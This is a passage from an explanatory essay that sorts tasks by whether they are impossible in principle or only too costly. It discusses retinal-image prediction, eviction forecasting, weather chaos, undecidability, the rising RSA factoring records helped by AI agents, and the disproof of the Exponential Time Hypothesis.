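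The retinal network partly fits the distinction between present facts and future events. It had an AUC of 0.97 for sex, which is already fixed when the camera takes the picture, but only 0.70 for later heart attacks and similar events. However, its AUC for smoking, which is also a fact about the present, was only 0.71. Performance depends on whether a fact has left a mark in the input, and a fact about the present may not have left one.

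The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that better data might allow better predictions. A survey may record a child's household income but not that a neighbour helps with homework every evening. *Large language models predict cognition and education* tested a richer source, short essays that people born in Britain in 1958 had written as children. Language models used these essays to predict cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment.

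This is good evidence that ordinary surveys miss useful information. It is weaker evidence about eviction, because an essay directly shows how well a child writes and reasons, and schooling depends heavily on those abilities. The study also covers only one generation in one country. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no data about a nine-year-old can include an accident at fourteen. But accidents probably matter more for some outcomes than for others, so "different in kind" seems too strong for outcomes that depend mostly on stable traits.

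### Showing that a task is impossible

Showing that a task is impossible requires an argument that would hold even if people had never tried it. The simplest such argument is that the input lacks the information the task requires, as when glare erases a lorry from a camera image. The past results of a fair lottery contain no information about the next draw, so no program can predict it better than by guessing.

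Sometimes the input has the information but not precisely enough. Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees that doubles every two days. After t days, the error is

0.1 × 2^(t/2)

which reaches 6.4 degrees on day 12. Halving the initial error would make the forecast useful for only two more days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is worse, because errors in smaller features, such as single clouds, double faster. Each improvement in measurement then gains less time than the one before. If successive improvements gained 4 days, 2 days, 1 day and so on, they would never gain more than 8 days in total. Scientists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks, though the exact figure is uncertain. The limit doesn't apply to averages, so anyone can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January.

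For other tasks, logic rules out any method that works in every case. One example is the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will ever finish. In 1958 the mathematician Andrey Markov proved that no program can determine, for every pair of four-dimensional spaces, whether they have the same topology. People and machines can still settle particular cases, as OpenAI's model did for the smooth version of the question.

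A task can also be impossible in practice because every method needs too much time or memory. For example, no conceivable computer could store a table with a response to every possible camera image. But most claims that a task needs too much time or memory apply only to known methods.

### How "too costly" changes

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole factored a 21-digit number and said the work had taken him "three years of Sundays". A phone can now factor the same number in under a second. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of factoring much larger numbers.

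From 2020 the public record for factoring RSA-type numbers was 829 bits, or 250 digits. That computation took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one processor core, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of AI coding agents. This took about two weeks and about $414,000 worth of computing, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). Later that month the public record rose to 896 bits.

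Lu used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve. He and the agents adapted existing software to graphics chips, which made the most expensive stage about ten times cheaper than the best earlier public work. For a number N, the sieve takes roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. This gives a rough idea of how the work grows:

| Size of number | Work compared with 829 bits |
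|---|---|
| 862 bits | 2.6 times |
| 896 bits | 6.7 times |
| 1,024 bits | 200 times |
| 2,048 bits | 230 billion times |

At Lu's costs, factoring a 1,024-bit number would take about $32 million, which a large company or a government could afford. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum for RSA today, would take about $37 quadrillion, or roughly 300 years of the world's economic output. Cheaper chips and better software won't make that affordable soon.

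A better algorithm could make factoring large numbers fast, since nobody has proved that it must be slow. A large enough quantum computer could already do it quickly with a method known since 1994. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast method for ordinary computers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) explains that the Anthropic paper at the centre of the panic did not concern RSA.

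Even a widely accepted assumption about how long a computation must take can be wrong. One example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT puzzles. Each puzzle has n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that each involve three variables, and the task is to find out whether any set of answers meets every condition. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis, from 1999, was that any method's running time must grow exponentially with n in the hardest cases. Hundreds of papers relied on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

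UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes how OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. For n = 1,000 variables, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹, while 2^√n, one example of slower growth, is about 3 billion. OpenAI's algorithm may still be too slow to use, but nobody can now cite the hypothesis to show that a faster one is impossible.

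### Sorting five tasks

These tests can be applied to a task without asking whether people can do it:

| Task | Does the input contain the answer? | Do small errors stay small? | Can one method handle every case? | Is it affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph | Usually | Yes | Yes, with some mistakes | Yes |
| Predict whether it will rain in Paris at noon in 90 days | Not precisely enough | No | No | No budget would help |
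| Find every endless loop in any program | Yes | Yes | No | No budget would help |
| Factor a 2,048-bit RSA number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not with published methods |
| Predict whether a nine-year-old's family will be evicted within six years | Only partly | Unknown | Yes, with many mistakes | Yes |

Machines can already do the retinal task. Factoring the RSA number is possible in principle, because the number determines its factors, but it is not feasible with any published method. No one can say when, if ever, a fast algorithm will appear.

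The forecast for Paris and the perfect loop-finder are impossible as stated, but easier versions of both are useful. A forecaster can use past records for that time of year to estimate the chance of rain. Programmers have tools that find many endless loops and report the remaining cases as undecided.

Eviction is the hardest of the five to classify. If accidents after a child turns nine affect the outcome, no program can reliably predict eviction for every family. A program could still estimate each family's risk, and better data might improve the estimate. The Fragile Families results don't show by how much, because they came from one set of surveys of a few thousand families.
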